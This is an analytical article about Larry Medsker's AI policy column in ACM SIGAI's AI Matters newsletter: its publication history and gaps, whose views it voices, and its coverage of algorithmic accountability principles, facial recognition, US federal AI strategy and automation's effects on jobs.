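# The AI policy column in AI Matters, the newsletter of ACM SIGAI

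## What the column is and how it is made

*AI Matters* is the quarterly newsletter of SIGAI, the special interest group on artificial intelligence within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. The newsletter has run a column on AI policy since early 2017, with long gaps. The column covers government plans, bills and reports, and the advice that ACM's policy committee gives to US officials. Larry Medsker has written nearly all of it. He is a professor of physics and computer science whose AI research was on neural networks and hybrid systems.

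SIGAI is mostly a conference and awards organisation. *SIGAI Annual Report* (Das, Mattei and colleagues, 2023) lists its five main activities as sponsoring conferences, giving awards, communicating with members, helping people attend conferences, and promoting education and outreach. Public policy gets one paragraph near the end, about Medsker, whom the group appointed as its public policy officer. Joining SIGAI cost students $11 and everyone else $25 in 2023, according to AI Matters' *Annotated Table of Contents* (2023). SIGAI emails the newsletter to members, archives it in ACM's Digital Library and puts it on an open website, so people can read the column without joining.

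Medsker's other positions matter to readers of the column because he often reports on bodies he belongs to. In the spring of 2017 he joined USACM, then ACM's policy council for the United States, and in 2023 he became chair of its successor, the US Technology Policy Committee (USTPC). He is also co-editor-in-chief of the Springer journal *AI and Ethics*. He worked at George Washington University for most of the column's life and is now at the University of Vermont, according to the biography in AIhub's *Larry Medsker*.

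### From blog post to newsletter to AIhub

The column grew out of a blog, also named AI Matters, where Medsker was posting policy items by November 2016, a few months before the newsletter printed any. Medsker set himself four goals in the first instalment, *AI Policy* (2017): to find outside groups interested in AI policy, encourage SIGAI members to work with them, pass policy ideas on to members, and start discussion by posting on the 1st and 15th of each month. Each issue of the newsletter would summarise selected posts.

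Much of the column repeats earlier posts with light trimming rather than summarising them. One early post on jobs, collected in ACM SIGAI's *Science & Technology Policy Forum*, included the question of whether AI professionals have a responsibility to seek data for their claims about employment. The spring 2017 column reused most of that post, including an estimate that half of US employment is at high risk of automation, but omitted the question.

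A post from 2019 can be traced from its first publication to its reuse in the column. On 9 September Medsker published ACM SIGAI's *National AI Strategy* (2019), a short item that links to recent federal documents and quotes at length from an Intel proposal for a US strategy. On 30 January 2020 the same text appeared on AIhub, a website that publishes AI news and articles by researchers, as part of Medsker's *AI Policy Matters* (2020). The AIhub version opens with the newsletter's standing description of the column, so AIhub republished the column, not the original post. By then Medsker had merged the strategy item with two others, one on workers changing jobs and one on the president's council of science advisers.

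The strategy item hardly changed between the blog and AIhub. Both versions quote a remark from Intel's call to action that the administration had issued an executive order "last month". President Trump signed that order on 11 February 2019, so the phrase was about half a year out of date on the blog and close to a year out of date on AIhub. Both versions also date the call to action to May 2018, which cannot be right for the quoted passage because it mentions the order. These are small errors, but they suggest that the later stages distributed the column with little further editing.

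The delay also made the column less useful for getting AI researchers to respond when the government asked for comments, which was one of Medsker's aims. In *AI Policy Matters* (2019), he pointed to two places where the same executive order promised public input, one of them a notice due within 90 days, and told readers to watch for ways in which USTPC could pass on their views. A blog post can reach readers in time to comment, but five months is usually too long to wait.

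In 2023 the column followed the blog even more closely. Medsker posted an update on USTPC's work, and the September column repeated it almost word for word, with the same five policy documents in the same order. The main addition was paragraph-long summaries of ACM bulletins.

The blog may no longer be part of this process. Mattei and Das (2025) relaunched the newsletter in *Letter from Chairs*, where they offered contributors a second outlet on AIhub and its sister site Robohub but did not mention the blog. The newsletter's current editor, Ella Scallan, works for the Association for the Understanding of Artificial Intelligence, which also runs AIhub, and this seems to have sped up publication. SIGAI posted the January 2026 issue on 5 February, and AIhub's *AI Matters* page dates its version of the policy column 4 March.

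### A column with long gaps

The column was regular for only part of the period, although its abstract called it regular for years. In 2017 it ran in three of the four issues, according to the contents lists in *Journal*, on the bibliographic site researchr. It was first called "AI Policy". By the first issue of 2019 it had become "AI Policy Matters", but its abstract still used the old name.

The first long break began in 2021. researchr lists the column in the first two issues of that year but not the last two. The publication list in rankdblp's *Larry R. Medsker* has no policy column for 2022 and only one for 2023, from September. So only one column appeared between the middle of 2021 and the end of 2025.

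The blog also went quiet over roughly the same period. On its front page, Medsker's 2023 post appeared directly above a notice for a webinar whose title matches a 2021 newsletter article. Das and colleagues reported in 2023 that Medsker planned to "renew" his policy posts, which implies that they had lapsed. The September 2023 abstract no longer included a promise of posts twice a month.

That column, Medsker's *AI Policy Matters* (2023), ended by announcing future instalments on emerging issues, but none came for more than two years. dblp's *AI Matters, Volume 10*, the listing in the main computer science bibliography, shows four issues in 2024, none with a policy column. The newsletter itself stopped appearing between December 2024 and October 2025, which Mattei and Das call "a short pause", but the column had already been missing for over a year by then, so the pause doesn't explain why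 it stopped. The cause is unclear. Medsker became chair of USTPC just as the gap began and may have lacked time, but he doesn't appear to have explained it.

The column returned one issue after the newsletter did. ACM SIGAI's *Volume 11, Issue 2, 2026* (2026), the January contents page, lists it under a new name, "AI Ethics & Policy", with a review of 2025 by Medsker alone. In July, ACM SIGAI's *Volume 11, Issue 4, 2026* (2026) listed a piece on agentic AI by Medsker and Sumit Virmani as a "feature". The July issue seems to be the latest. On a quarterly schedule, another was due in October 2026, but none had appeared by early December.

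### Whose opinion is it?

At least three parties speak in the column, and the layout does little to keep them apart.

The first is Medsker himself. His commentary tends to be brief, a few sentences between quotations, and he is willing to take sides. In the spring of 2017 he wrote that it was time "to discuss and advocate policies" on education, redefining employment and alternate economic systems. No committee had voted on that, but a reader could easily mistake one professor's view for the group's, because he often writes "we" and the standing abstract invites comments that would build a body of ideas "representing the SIGAI members".

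The second is USTPC, earlier called USACM. ACM SIGAI's *USACM* (2017), the post in which Medsker announced that he had joined the council, gives the clearest account of its rules. USACM was ACM's point of contact with the US government and public on computing policy, except for science and mathematics education, which another committee handled. It had seven standing committees, on subjects such as privacy, security and voting, and three working groups, including one on algorithmic accountability (the principle that institutions answer for decisions they make with algorithms). Its executive committee could adopt official positions by majority vote, but these were USACM's own and "not necessarily" ACM's. The council still used the old name in March 2018, when ACM SIGAI's *FaceBook, Google, and Bias* passed on "News from USACM", but it was USTPC by the first column of 2019. Medsker said in 2017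 that he wanted AI topics to reach the council and council news to reach SIGAI members, though the column mostly documents the latter.

In the 2023 column, Medsker described ACM and USTPC as "non-profit, non-lobbying, and entirely apolitical". He didn't define "non-lobbying", but his next sentence suggests that the committee supplies expertise and leaves decisions to others. It describes the mission as helping policymakers, scientists and the public understand computing well enough to make technically informed decisions. He similarly wrote that the primary goal of ACM's TechBriefs, short bulletins that each cover the policy issues raised by one technology, is to inform readers about specific policies "rather than advocate for" them.

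USTPC as a whole takes policy positions, even though it is described as "non-lobbying". Its predecessor's charter allowed them, and the documents Medsker lists include comments to the White House on national AI priorities and a June 2020 statement calling for the suspension of much of the use of facial recognition. "Non-lobbying" most plausibly means that the committee answers consultations and publishes principles but does not campaign for parties or work to get particular bills passed. The TechBriefs come closer to the stated ideal of "inform rather than advocate", but they also contain recommendations. By Medsker's summary, the one on safer algorithmic systems, with Ben Shneiderman as lead author, calls on governments to give safety high priority in research and policy, and the then-forthcoming one on generative AI says that "swift but proportionate policy action is needed". Both advocate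 action, though not specific laws.

Das and colleagues note that Medsker helped to write committee statements and produce TechBriefs on AI. The 2023 column is therefore a committee chair's account of his own committee's output, as he openly says. It is a useful guide to the documents, but readers should not expect it to include criticism of them.

Positions from SIGAI itself are much harder to find, and the one clear attempt at one did not concern AI regulation. In early 2017, SIGAI's officers considered making a statement after President Trump ordered the suspension of visas for nationals of seven countries. The draft in ACM SIGAI's *SIGAI Statement on New Federal Policies* (2017) expressed the same concern as ACM about the administration's orders and pointed members towards the March for Science on 22 April. In a second draft on the blog, the march appeared in the accompanying post instead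 of the statement. The version that Medsker (2017), in *AI Policy*, printed that spring no longer mentioned the president or his orders. It quoted ACM on the free movement and expression of scientists, and added that SIGAI was working on policies for inclusive participation in its activities.

Each revision removed something political, but the executive committee still asked USACM, ACM's policy council, for permission to disseminate the result. No reply from USACM has come to light, so it is unclear whether the statement ever became an official SIGAI position. The episode does show that SIGAI had little freedom to speak for itself, since it could discuss and draft a view but looked to the council before speaking in public. There seems to be no comparable statement on AI policy itself, and it is safest to assume that any opinion in the column belongs to Medsker or to whomever he is quoting.

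### Who read it

The little evidence of readership available suggests a small active audience. Medsker constantly asked for responses, and early posts end with lines like "Your thoughts?" The national strategy post shows three comments. This is only one post, and the comments may or may not have had substance, but three comments fall far short of the member-built knowledge base he hoped for.

ACM's Digital Library lists only one article citing the spring 2018 instalment, *AI policy* (2018), a 2020 piece about manufacturers adopting AI in the journal of the Surface Finishing Society of Japan. The low count is weak evidence against the column's usefulness, because researchers who find a report or bill through a digest cite the report or bill itself.

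Republication on AIhub probably did more for the column's reach. AIhub's *AI Matters* list includes at least four policy columns, three under the older name and the January 2026 review. AIhub reaches people who have never heard of SIGAI, but it doesn't show reader numbers for these pieces. The figures SIGAI does publish are for its Twitter account, which grew from 833 to 949 followers over the year to mid-2023, with posts averaging about 2,400 views. Those posts also covered awards, funding and AIhub articles, so the figures give a rough idea of the group's public reach but are little use for estimating the policy column's readership.

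All of these measures miss what may well be most of the audience, the people who read the newsletter in their email and did nothing visible afterwards. They also miss the outcome Medsker named at the start, members taking part in policy work. In 2023 he was still inviting SIGAI's experts to help USTPC choose topics, draft documents and brief policymakers. A count of members who accepted would be better evidence than comments or citations, but neither SIGAI nor USTPC seems to have published one.

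## Algorithmic accountability and facial recognition

In January 2017, as the column was starting, USACM published seven principles for institutions that use algorithms to make decisions about people, for example on credit, jobs or healthcare. In USACM's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), the council gave several reasons why outsiders may be unable to tell whether such a decision is biased. The algorithm may be hard to explain, transparency may cost too much or give away trade secrets, and revealing the data may breach people's privacy. USACM wanted policymakers to hold these institutions to the same standards as institutions where humans make the decisions. The principles, in shortened form, are:

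1. Awareness: everyone who owns, designs, builds or uses a system should know what biases it may have and what harm they can do.
2. Access and redress: regulators should encourage ways for people to question decisions that harm them and to get redress.
3. Accountability: institutions are responsible for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even if they can't explain in detail how the algorithms reached them.
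4. Explanation: institutions should preferably explain both the procedure an algorithm follows and the specific decisions it makes.
5. Data provenance: builders should describe how they collected the training data and look for biases in it. Public scrutiny works best, but privacy, trade secrets or the risk of people gaming the system can justify limiting access to qualified people.
6. Auditability: institutions should record models, algorithms, data and decisions, so that someone can audit them if they suspect harm.
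7. Validation and testing: institutions should test their models rigorously, including routine tests for discriminatory harm, and preferably publish the results.

Accountability is the most demanding principle, because it stops an institution from blaming a decision on software it doesn't understand. Much of the rest is weaker, since USACM only "encouraged" institutions to explain their decisions and publish their tests, and didn't ask regulators to make redress compulsory. In ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias*, Stuart Shapiro, then chair of USACM, acknowledged that the principles "cannot guarantee that there will be no biased algorithms", but said they would keep computing professionals on the lookout for bias.

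### What members heard in 2017

ACM's European policy council endorsed the principles, and the two councils released them jointly on 25 May. A week later, Medsker reprinted all seven in full in ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) and added very little of his own.

In his next post, ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Accountability* (16 June 2017), Medsker reported that individuals and groups were calling for independent oversight of biased, faulty and malicious algorithms, and he recommended a lecture on the subject by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. Independent oversight was a gap in USACM's principles, which asked institutions to keep records for an audit but didn't say who should carry it out.

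Medsker also summarised an article by another computer scientist, Ed Felten, on what people mean when they complain that an algorithm is unexplained. Felten distinguished four complaints:

- Someone is keeping the relevant information confidential.
- The algorithm is too complex to describe, although people may still understand its effects on them.
- The algorithm's workings are clear and the statistics support it, but the result doesn't make sense given what we know of the world.
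- Using the algorithm is unjust.

These complaints need different remedies. Disclosure deals with confidentiality, but a bank could publish every detail of its lending model and still treat people unjustly. USACM's principle on explanation doesn't separate these cases, so Felten's article was useful. Medsker thought SIGAI should contribute its own account of what it means to explain an AI system, including how much depends on the learning algorithm and how much on the choice of data and design.

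On 14 September USACM held a panel at the National Press Club in Washington. ACM (2017) advertised it as a discussion of the statement's importance and of how academia, government and industry could cooperate on the principles. Medsker attended and reported two main points in ACM SIGAI's *National Press Club USACM Panel* (2017). The first was that problems often lie more in the training data than in the algorithm "in the strict sense". The second was a question about how policy, or an "independent clearinghouse", might identify fair and problematic systems. He didn't report who raised the clearinghouse, how it would work or whether the panel liked it, though a video of the panel was available.

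### From seven principles to nine

ACM's US and European policy committees revised the principles in October 2022. *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) kept the substance of the original seven principles, merged them into five and added four more, on legitimacy and competency; security and privacy; maintainability; and environmental impact. Jeanna Matthews had spoken on the 2017 panel, and its moderator, Simson Garfinkel, also contributed to the new text.

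The first of the 2022 principles is legitimacy and competency. The 2017 principles assumed that an institution would use an algorithm and set out how to use it fairly. Under the 2022 version, designers first need a scientific basis for the system's intended use, and the people it affects should widely accept it as legitimate. A footnote lists inferring personality from facial images as an example of a project that nobody should deploy.

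The revision is also firmer about outside checks. It recommends mandatory independent verification for systems with a critical impact on life and well-being, which is close to the oversight Medsker described in June 2017. The 2017 text let institutions cite trade secrets to allow only qualified people access. Baeza-Yates and Matthews kept that exception but added that it must not prevent third-party scrutiny or excuse developers from fixing errors. ACM (2022) also highlighted a recommendation that policymakers require audit trails, whereas USACM had only advised institutions to keep records.

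Accountability now covers the whole system as an organisation deploys it, and organisations that find problems should document when they would suspend or end its use. These are substantial improvements, but they came out during the column's long gap, when the blog was also quiet, so it seems neither reported them at the time.

### Facial recognition: ban it or regulate it?

In August 2019, Medsker worried in his posts that regulation of facial recognition (software that identifies a person, or verifies an identity, from an image of the face) would hurt researchers. By early 2021, he was asking whether researchers should refrain from some work on the technology.

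Medsker's *About Face* (ACM SIGAI, 2019) began with benign uses of facial recognition, such as software in China that tells individual pandas apart, and then listed attempts to restrict the technology. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, had become the first three cities to limit its use for identifying people. A forthcoming bill would keep it out of public housing, and the digital rights group Fight for the Future wanted to ban all federal government surveillance that used it. Medsker warned that restrictions might extend to research and that regulations "could have negative consequences for AI researchers". His list doesn't support this worry, because every item is about the use of facial recognition rather than research on it, except for one about deepfakes on social media, which are a different technology.

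On 10 June 2020 Medsker returned to the subject with Farhana Faruqe, a doctoral student at George Washington University. In ACM SIGAI's *AI and Facial Recognition* (2020) they described six kinds of discrimination, taken from research on fairness in machine learning. Direct discrimination is worse treatment because of a protected attribute such as race, while indirect discrimination works through a stand-in such as a zip code. Systemic discrimination comes from an organisation's policies and customs. Statistical discrimination means judging someone by the average of their group, as in the racial profiling of drivers. A difference between groups is "explainable" if a legitimate factor accounts for it, as in one dataset where men earn more than women because they work longer hours, and "unexplainable" otherwise.

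Medsker and Faruqe presented this as bias that pertains "especially to facial recognition", but none of their examples involves a face, and the categories fit the technology badly. A face-matching system can fail more often for darker-skinned people without using race, or a stand-in for race, as an input. A shortage of darker faces in the training data might explain the gap, but few people would accept that as a justification the way they might accept working hours. The post is a decent introduction to the vocabulary of fairness research but covers little of how face matching goes wrong.

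Medsker and Faruqe then asked whether AI and other technologies should be banned instead of regulated, and whether a ban is even possible. They didn't answer, but noted that people can disagree about which ethical principles are correct. They also quoted IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who had just told Congress that IBM no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition and opposed anyone's use of it for mass surveillance or racial profiling.

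### What USTPC asked for

Twenty days later, on 30 June, USTPC called for "an immediate suspension" of current and future use of facial recognition by private and government users (ACM, 2020). The call covered only circumstances "known or reasonably foreseeable to be prejudicial to established human and legal rights".

Because of that condition, "ban" is too strong a word for the request, although Biometric Update's *ACM adds to its list of principles on responsible algorithmic systems* used it. Unlocking your own phone with your face would presumably remain acceptable, while a police search likely to lead to wrongful arrests would not. The request is still very broad. It applies to companies as well as the police, and to systems that are already running. Users could not excuse themselves by saying they hadn't known about a harm they should have foreseen. The announcement didn't say who would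 decide what is foreseeable.

USTPC also gave no end date for the pause. Its chair, James Hendler, wanted "a pause until we can get this technology under proper controls". AIhub's *ACM statement on facial recognition technology* (2020) lists some of the controls. Error rates would have to be broken down by sex, race and other relevant features. Organisations would have to give public notice before and during a system's use, and accept full legal responsibility for any harm. They would also have to "fully" understand a system's biases and their effects before using it for decisions that could seriously damage someone's rights. It's hard to see how anyone could meet that last requirement to everyone's satisfaction, so the pause could last indefinitely.

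In ACM SIGAI's blog post *USTPC in the News* (2020), published on 11 July, Medsker quoted the committee's finding that the technology too often shows clear bias and can cause "profound injury". He linked to the full statement but left out the committee's main demand, a suspension, which bore directly on the question he and Faruqe had asked a month earlier.

Medsker was more forceful about research in early 2021, in an item that AIhub later republished. He complained that journals and conferences "continue to publish bad science in facial recognition", particularly attempts to link faces to human characteristics. He noted that researchers who do this are sometimes called "machine-assisted phrenologists", after the discredited practice of judging character from the shape of the skull. He pointed out that genetic, biomedical and cybersecurity research already has limits, and that computing societies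 could disapprove of harmful research areas too.

Medsker named four sources of restraint: peer pressure on academic and corporate researchers, laws and regulations, organisations' desire to avoid bad publicity, and vigilance by journals. Only laws and regulations are binding, and by his own account journals were not vigilant enough at the time. In the next item, on AI ethics more generally, he wrote that public and community pressure "may be quicker and more acceptable" than regulation, and that the ideal was an AI community that regulates itself. He never went as far in these posts as USTPC, which had concluded that some uses should stop until better controls existed. Some caution is reasonable in a column meant to start a discussion, but members needed to know what the committee had asked for in order to discuss it.

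### The case for regulated use

ACM published a TechBrief on facial recognition in February 2022. According to Biometric Update's *ACM public briefing emphasizes facial recognition risks, SIA argues for responsible policy*, ACM advised readers to consider such systems biased "absent evidence to the contrary" and argued that they were not trustworthy enough to replace identification by a human in many high-stakes applications. infoDOCKET's *A New ACM TechBrief Spotlights Privacy, Ethics Problems with Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) highlighted the estimate that well over 80 million Americans, nearly a quarter of the population, lived in places that had banned or heavily restricted the technology.

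ACM also claimed in the TechBrief that companies and governments were increasingly deciding that the only responsible course was not to use facial recognition at all. The trade news site Biometric Update objected that the same document described growing use by government and in the wider market, and that ACM hadn't addressed the contradiction. This criticism seems fair.

The Security Industry Association, a trade group, made the opposite case in a letter to the leaders of both houses of Congress. Its chief executive, Don Erickson, argued that the public could come to trust facial recognition in policing and border control if users followed rules on transparency, clearly defined purposes and high accuracy. The association also wanted:

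- timely deletion of biometric data
- clear information on whether a system verifies a claimed identity or searches for an unknown person
- agency policies that guarantee constitutional rights
- ways to opt in or out, except where public safety is involved.

It argued that organisations could avoid bias by using test results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

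The association's members sell this technology, so its support is unsurprising, but like USTPC, it wanted disclosure, testing and written policies. USTPC would suspend the harmful uses until these controls were in place, while the association would let agencies keep using the technology under the association's own rules. The exception for public safety is the weakest part of the association's case, because a mistake in policing can deprive someone of their liberty. The argument about bias depends on the test results.

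### The 35% figure

The posts contain only one error rate. In June 2020 Medsker and Faruqe quoted the writer Yaroslav Kuflinski, who claimed that facial recognition systems "naturally discriminate against non-whites, women, and children", with errors of up to 35% for non-white women.

The figure almost certainly comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial systems and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. But they tested the systems on classifying faces as male or female, not on identifying people.

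Gender classification offers two possible answers, so a coin toss would be wrong about half the time. A face-matching system gives two images a similarity score, and its operator chooses how high the score must be to count as a match. The system can wrongly match images of two different people or fail to match two images of the same person. An error rate for gender classification doesn't measure how often either mistake happens. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report for Congress, shows that agencies and companies often use "facial recognition" for both tasks. In 2023, NIST split its tests into separate programmes for the two.

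Newer tests of face matching support the claim that performance differs between groups, but they don't support the 35% figure. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2023 study, sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security, of 158 systems. In 99% of them, similarity scores were higher for lighter-skinned people, and in 74% they were lower for women. A lower score may still be high enough for a correct match, so these figures don't measure differences in error rates. Biometric Update's *Tech optimism collides with public skepticism over FRT, AI in policing* reports that NIST has found most algorithms more likely to misidentify people of colour, women and the elderly, but that the most accurate ones show very small differences.

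The choice of system therefore matters a great deal. Another study for the department, from 2025, found that in certain realistic conditions, some current systems built on older, non-proprietary methods detected 99.7% of lighter-skinned people's faces but only about 76% of darker-skinned people's. These systems failed to find the remaining faces at all, before any matching began. The Security Industry Association was right that a careful buyer can avoid much of the bias, but people are still exposed to it when buyers are careless.

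Biometric Update also reported that seven people in the US were known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false match and later cleared, and that six of them were Black. Seven cases are too few to estimate a rate, and wrongful arrests depend partly on what the police do with a match.

More accurate software wouldn't settle the matter for USTPC either, because USTPC worded its condition in terms of rights, not error rates. Even perfect matching would leave concerns about privacy and consent. For example, the Congressional Research Service describes a phone app that US immigration agents reportedly use to photograph people and search for their faces in a government database. The agents don't have to let anyone opt out, and the government keeps each photograph for 15 years.

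American lawmakers have banned some uses of facial recognition and regulated others. Boston and Portland, Oregon, strictly limit public and private use, while Colorado and Washington require a warrant or court order for certain uses, such as continuous surveillance.

### Did USTPC repeat its call in 2025?

Medsker returned to facial recognition in the January 2026 column. In the version published on AIhub, *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025 and what to expect* (2026), he wrote that USTPC had "reaffirmed its long-standing stance" by calling for a pause on deployments in high-risk settings where effects on civil rights are foreseeable.

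This is hard to confirm. Medsker cites only a general list of USTPC's policy products for 2025, without the title or date of any statement. ACM's annual report on the committee for the year to June 2024 lists eleven policy documents, none of them about facial recognition, and there doesn't seem to be a well-known statement from 2025 either. Medsker submitted that report as the committee's chair, so he was well placed to know about later work, and the committee may have repeated its view in a document on another subject. Until someone identifies such a document, it's safer to date USTPC's position to June 2020.

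His wording is also narrower than the original. The committee's 2020 call wasn't limited to "high-risk settings" and explicitly included systems already in use, whereas a pause on "deployments" could mean only new ones. If USTPC did reaffirm its position in these terms, it also softened that position.

The same paragraph of the column cites *Gender Shades*, this time by name, as evidence that models used in hiring, credit, public benefits and education still reflect historical inequalities. Buolamwini and Gebru published the study in 2018, so it can't show what happened in 2025, and they didn't test any of those models.

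## Government AI strategy, data and jobs

In the spring of 2017, Medsker had almost no federal AI policy to report. The Trump administration had not yet filled key posts, and he doubted that public policy would keep pace with the technology. He promised to monitor what the administration did about AI and how its budgets affected research.

He kept that promise mostly by quoting. His post on the White House's 10 May 2018 summit on AI for industry, ACM SIGAI's *White House AI Summit* (2018), consisted almost entirely of passages from the government's summary, including praise for its "free market approach to scientific discovery". His coverage of the next three years is much the same, and his own opinions appear mainly in posts on regulation and jobs.

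### From executive order to law

President Trump signed *Executive Order 13859* (White House, 2019) on 11 February 2019, launching the American AI Initiative. The initiative directed federal agencies to give priority to AI research, improve access to government data and computing, help set technical standards and train workers. Ten days later, in ACM SIGAI's *AAII and EAAI* (2019), Medsker reprinted the order's opening section and pointed out its opportunities for public comment. He also quoted the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that called for more congressional funding, "light-touch regulation" and no export restrictions. Medsker himself asked who would provide workers with practical, affordable retraining by 2030.

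The order has lasted. According to the White House, Congress wrote its five main lines of work into the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, counted 94 government-wide AI requirements and included the order among the documents that impose such requirements.

In June 2019 the White House updated its strategic plan for AI research, which guides federal agencies' research spending. Seven of the plan's eight strategies, including those on long-term research, safety and shared datasets, came from the 2016 version. The eighth, on partnerships between government, universities and industry, was new. Wright (2019), in *White House Releases National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, cited as an example the research on fairness in AI that the National Science Foundation (NSF) was supporting with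 Amazon. Medsker only quoted the plan's description of the new strategy, though a policy column might have asked how independent such research would be. His post of 2 July, ACM SIGAI's *US and G20 AI Policy*, also contradicts itself on the origin of the seven older strategies, attributing them first to 2016 and then to the February order. The 2020 Act required regular updates of the plan, and the Biden administration published one in 2023.

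On 22 October 2019 Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, with most of its 16 members from industry. ACM SIGAI's *PCAST and AI Plan* (2019) named the council's leaders, quoted its remit and offered no opinion on the industry majority. Presidents tend to remake this council. Biden chose new co-chairs in January 2021, and Trump re-created it in January 2025.

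The same post described a much bigger proposal by Senator Charles Schumer to spend $100 billion over five years on basic research in AI and related fields. When AIhub republished the Medsker column in January 2020, the column still mentioned the council but not Schumer's plan. The plan was probably the wrong one to drop, because it became the Endless Frontier Act and then, with far less money, a new technology directorate at NSF under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

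The two research bills of June 2020 mattered more directly to SIGAI's members because both offered resources to researchers. One would set up a task force to plan how to "build, deploy, govern, and sustain a national research cloud", according to Next TV's *Legislation Would Create AI Research Cloud*. Researchers across the country would share the cloud's data and computing power. The other would create at least six AI research institutes, fund grants and have NIST develop guidance on AI. On the ACM SIGAI blog, Medsker quoted Politico's descriptions of both bills without comment. The quotation appears under the date "Thursday, June 2", but June 2 was a Tuesday. The Medsker column that AIhub republished that November omitted the bills but reused the post's material on facial recognition.

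Both ideas got into law. The 2020 Act covered the research institutes, and Stanford HAI's *Congress Gets Serious About Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that the defence bill containing the Act also provided for planning the research cloud. In 2023 the task force recommended a pilot, according to FedScoop, and NSF started one in early 2024, according to CRA's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025). The cloud still had no permanent legal basis in spring 2026, but ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource* describes a bill of 29 April that would provide one.

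The White House opened the National AI Initiative Office on 12 January 2021 to oversee the national AI strategy and coordinate research and policy across the government, as the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *White House launches the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office* (2021) reported. Medsker covered the launch four days later in ACM SIGAI's *OSTP News* (2021), naming the office's director, Lynne Parker, and the committee that would supervise it. He mentioned that the defence act built on earlier bills, but he didn't say that it included the research cloud he had reported in June, or that it turned much of the 2019 order into law. Even someone who read every post could easily have missed that the separate announcements belonged to one programme. The Act is still law, though it's harder to tell how much the office does now.

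The last of these measures was the final report of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise on AI for security and defence. The commission published it on 1 March 2021 and, according to Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report*, proposed a strategy to make the country "AI-ready by 2025". In ACM SIGAI's *NSCAI Final Report*, Medsker quoted the commission's warning that America was unprepared "to defend or compete in the AI era" and gave the number of chapters, but described none of the recommendations. The law firm Wiley's newsletter, in *Key Commission on AI Recommends Privacy and Civil Liberties Protections* (2021), highlighted proposals on domestic uses of AI that would have interested readers of Medsker's posts on facial recognition. The commission closed later in 2021. The 2025 deadline has also passed, and whether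 the country met it is debatable because "AI-ready" is a loose term.

### Who should regulate AI?

Medsker took a firmer position on regulation. In another ACM SIGAI blog post, from around June 2019, he argued that non-binding principles would not make some companies accountable, and that companies should answer for how they design a product as well as how it performs in tests. He doubted that governments, international organisations or big corporations were the best bodies to write and enforce the rules. He said that new regulation takes a long time and faces pressure from lobbyists, and that the administration at the time opposed it.

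His alternative was for clearinghouses, consumer groups and professional societies to endorse safe and ethical AI products. He thought well-publicised endorsements might work faster and better than government rules. The proposal gives ACM a possible role, but his own objection to non-binding principles also applies to it, because a company that ignores voluntary principles can ignore endorsements too unless its customers insist on them. He didn't explain who would pay for the testing or how the endorsers would stay independent of the companies they assessed.

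### Work and automation

Medsker wrote about jobs in ACM SIGAI's *AI and Future Employment* (2017), two years before the executive order. He suspected that the usual reassurance, that new jobs will replace the old ones, might be a rationalisation, because AI and data science might be changing work faster than the industrial revolution had. This worry led him to call for new policies on education, employment and economic systems.

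He returned to education in ACM SIGAI's *Educational Policy for AI and an Uncertain Labor Market* (2018), where he argued that existing policies probably couldn't do enough even for the workforce of 2024. By then, children who were in middle school in 2018 would be old enough for low-skilled jobs, and that year's new college students would be ready for skilled ones. He expected technical workers to program less and spend more time checking and interpreting what machines produced.

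ACM SIGAI's *WEF Report on the Future of Jobs* (2018) cited a forecast that more jobs could appear than disappear by 2022. Seven months later, ACM SIGAI's *New Jobs in the Future of Work* (2019) attributed to McKinsey an estimate that automation would destroy 375 million jobs worldwide by 2030. McKinsey's figure was the top of its range for workers who might have to switch to a different type of occupation, not an estimate of jobs lost.

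Medsker's main point in that post holds up better. He asked how many of the new jobs would be in data science and AI, and noted that inconsistent job titles made even the current number hard to estimate. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) puts the number of data scientists in the United States at over a quarter of a million, though the Bureau of Labor Statistics didn't recognise the occupation until 2018. The occupation has grown fast, but it is tiny next to the half of US employment that Medsker's 2017 post placed at high risk. It is also unclear whether AI is already eliminating jobs. Wladawsky-Berger reports that employment growth has fallen in every sector among young people with and without degrees, so the wider economy may be the cause.

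The boldest proposal came in ACM SIGAI's *Work Transition* (2019). Medsker suggested three kinds of work that could replace lost jobs:

- designing and coding in AI, data science and engineering
- other jobs that AI makes more pleasant or interesting, possibly including gig work and crowdsourcing
- work that people love and that the government pays them a living wage to do.

His example of the last was "dramatic funding increases" for the National Endowment for the Arts and the National Endowment for the Humanities. He thought grants for artists, musicians, music organisations and informal arts teaching could enrich communities and provide an income for millions of people, which would be much better for the economy and society than large-scale unemployment. He also thought redesigned work could give people meaning, purpose and dignity.

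Medsker didn't estimate what the idea would cost. Paying $30,000 a year to just one million people would take $30 billion, nearly 100 times the roughly $310 million that the two endowments together received in 2019. It could still be a good policy, but it would be a new national welfare programme rather than a larger arts budget. He also compared it only with mass unemployment, though comparing it with retraining or plain cash payments would be more useful. The McKinsey report he quoted in the same post predicted "work for everyone tomorrow". If that is right, the mass unemployment he wanted to prevent might never happen.

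His views on timing also became more careful, though he never said that he had changed his mind. In 2017 he wrote that AI's impact was happening much faster than that of past developments. Around the end of 2019, in *AI Revolution or Evolution*, he responded to an article by Jeffrey Funk, who argued that AI would take years to raise productivity. Medsker found many of Funk's examples unconvincing because they hardly involved AI. But he reasoned that new technologies take about seven years to spread and that startups often struggle, so a large economic effect would need at least a decade. He suggested judging the question in 2030 to 2035. He thought data science could have a dramatic effect sooner, partly because it doesn't require manufacturing physical products.

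### Do policymakers neglect data?

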